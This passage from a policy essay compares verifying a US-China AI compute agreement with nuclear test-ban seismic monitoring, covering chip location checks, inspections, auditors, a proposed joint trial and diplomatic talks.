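Sixteen H100s could reach the lower threshold in nine days and the upper one in about two and a half years. The chip limit therefore supports the ban fairly well, but an unmonitored owner could easily do a run that needs approval without getting it.

Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, because the alternatives are immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as deployable now, although it is labour-intensive and does not provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check chips' locations remotely. A chip would answer signed messages from servers around the world, and the delay would limit how far it could be from each server, much as the arrival times of seismic waves limit where an earthquake could have occurred. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond,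 so if a server receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is less than 1,000 km away. However, if the owner extracted the chip's private key, another machine could answer in its place.

Declaring test sites was a small concession, since each superpower already knew the other's main sites, but gathering chips would disrupt thousands of ordinary businesses and universities. The draft agreement also restricts AI research, and test bans have no equivalent restriction. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

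### What else would the sensor learn?

A sensor in a data centre sits beside trade secrets and possibly military ones, unlike a seismometer 100 km from a test site, which records explosions, earthquakes and passing lorries.

| Instrument | Evidence about compliance | What else it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Seismometer 100 km from a test site | Time, place and approximate size of an explosion | Yields of lawful tests |
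| Power meter for a whole data centre | Total activity and perhaps the rhythm of training | How busy the owner is and when it trains |
| Network tap | Whether the chips did the declared work | The model, its training data and its code |
| Log made by the chip | The most detailed record of the work | The same secrets, and possibly a way in for hackers |
| Resident inspector | Number and type of chips, and how they connect | Layout, suppliers and weak points in security |

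AI instruments that provide better evidence generally also expose more sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman describe this transparency-security trade-off, which seismologists largely escaped because moving a seismometer closer to a test site improved the signal without revealing a warhead's design. The possible loss is also greater with AI, because a rival that copied a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) would have the model, while a rival that learned the yield of a Soviet test still had to build its own bomb.

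Engineers have partial remedies. An information barrier would keep the raw measurements inside a sealed device and release only an agreed answer, such as "matches the declaration". A tamper-evident log would include in each entry a hash of the one before, so that the hashes would no longer match if someone changed an old entry. But the host must trust the device not to reveal the raw measurements, and the monitor must trust its output to be accurate, so neither will want to use a device that the other built alone.

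### Private auditors before governments

In 1986 a private American group put seismometers in Kazakhstan while the US government was refusing to negotiate a test ban. AI companies could likewise admit outside auditors before any treaty. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and let third parties verify the figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how this could work, with each company logging the chip-hours, user, model and purpose of every job. In the paper's example, a company that slows down cuts the share of its computing used to make models more capable from 66 to 20 per cent.

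Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that with further measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total, a company with a million H100-equivalents could still hide the work of 60,000 of them, about three-quarters of the computing power Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's campus at Horinger.

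This would be a good way to develop methods, but we would learn less from it than from the Kazakh stations about what a rival will accept. The visiting scientists at those stations came from the other superpower and brought their own instruments. Auditors of American companies would probably be American or allied, and would start from the companies' own logs.

Export controls are another chance to practise verification. The checks in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) include a live video tour of a data centre, in which an auditor directs the camera to confirm that restricted chips are where the buyer says they are. The paper presents such checks as a test of tools for later international agreements. However, buyers accept them to get the chips, and the US government would not undergo the same checks.

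### A joint trial

In an AI version of the 1988 experiment, each side would run a known workload while the other side measured it. This could be less sensitive for the host than the original, which involved nuclear devices, because the host could train a published model on public text, using a few hundred chips wiped beforehand. Visitors would learn how much energy each operation takes on unfamiliar hardware, which is one of the largest unknowns in estimates made from outside.

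Disguised work could make that calibration inaccurate, so a useful trial would also include deliberate cheating. In each of 20 sessions, a coin toss could decide whether the host hides a training run among other work. Visitors who were only guessing would have about a 2 per cent chance of judging 15 or more sessions correctly, so a score that high would be fair evidence that their method worked.

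Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for experts to try to defeat the tools. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) includes trial inspections of data centres, but only as the fifth phase in building an international AI agency. The United States and China do not seem to have arranged a joint trial. The nearest equivalent is a joint study by Chinese and Western researchers, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November. It discusses how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust.

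### Experts, talks and a secretariat

The Geneva seismologists met for twenty years before there was a treaty, and their practice exchanges exposed faults that nobody would have found in a document. Belfield proposes building on the international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. When he wrote, the network linked the United States with its allies and partners but did not include China. The Geneva group, by contrast, included the Soviet Union within about a year.

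Official US-China talks on AI moved quickly in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*), and they had held the first by late September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the Washington summit that month, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no way of checking that either side does so. The two leaders also agreed that humans should make major military decisions involving AI, but did not explain how this would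 work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

An incident channel carries only what its owner decides to report. The two sides could still practice using it by sending each other reports of invented incidents and seeing what goes wrong.

The CTBTO's division of labour, in which a secretariat reports data and governments judge them, would be harder to copy. Under the draft agreement, a technical body would coordinate verification, a council led by the United States and China would govern, and those two countries would also each run their own checks. The agency Belfield proposes would go further by certifying countries' AI rules, a kind of verdict the CTBTO avoids giving, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Leaving verdicts to governments would also be difficult, because an AI secretariat could probably share only filtered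 results, not full records as the CTBTO does. Smaller states and university scientists would have to trust much of the secretariat's analysis without being able to check it.

### Starting early

The treaty seismic network has operated for decades without a treaty in force. Governments could start AI monitoring in the same way, with voluntary reports and visits, and the draft agreement includes a staged version of this. Delay in bringing an agreement into force would do more harm than it did with seismology, where test sites stayed in place during negotiations. Companies install more chips every month, and tracing those already sold is harder than registering new ones. Voluntary arrangements are also easy to suspend, as happened with Russia's radionuclide stations in 2019.

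Research has to start even earlier. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one secure add-on processor for existing chips in under two years, but only if someone funded the work. Baker and colleagues suggest AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA as funders. DARPA funded Vela Uniform under its earlier name, ARPA. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (August 2026) described the people working on the technology as a small group of engineers. Satellites and power analysis, like seismology, are useful to a government even without a treaty, whereas a device that works only if a rival agrees to install it is much less useful without one.

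### Who else would want the sensors?

Countries were willing to host seismographs because the instruments were also useful for earthquake science. AI monitoring has no obvious equivalent, though several civil uses could provide some of the same incentive.

Grid management is the most natural use for power meters, because grid operators already have to deal with the swings in demand from large training runs. The meters would be cheap and would reveal relatively little. Seismologists and test-ban monitors both wanted the seismic signal intact, but grid operators want to smooth out the swings in demand, for example with batteries. That would erase the pattern that shows a monitor when a site is training.

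Chip makers already build some of the hardware that AI monitoring could use. Their chips include features that check a machine's software and protect data during processing, because customers want protection against hackers. A company that fears the theft of its models has good reason to buy more of this hardware. But it wants to keep outsiders out, so it may welcome the hardware and still refuse to share the readings.

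Incident reporting has the most diplomatic support, since the US and Chinese governments have both accepted a channel for it. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations of AI theft. Regular reports would get officials on both sides used to exchanging data, but they would not measure training.

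Belfield's proposed incentive for accepting monitoring is access to chips. Many steps in making chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A country that accepted monitoring in return for chips would be in much the same position as the institutions that received a free WWSSN station in the 1960s. The offer would give the United States little reason to accept monitoring, because its companies design most of the best chips. China is building its own chip industry because of American export controls. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that those controls were still in dispute after the Shenzhen meeting. The WWSSN also failed to include some major powers, with no stations in China or the Soviet bloc.
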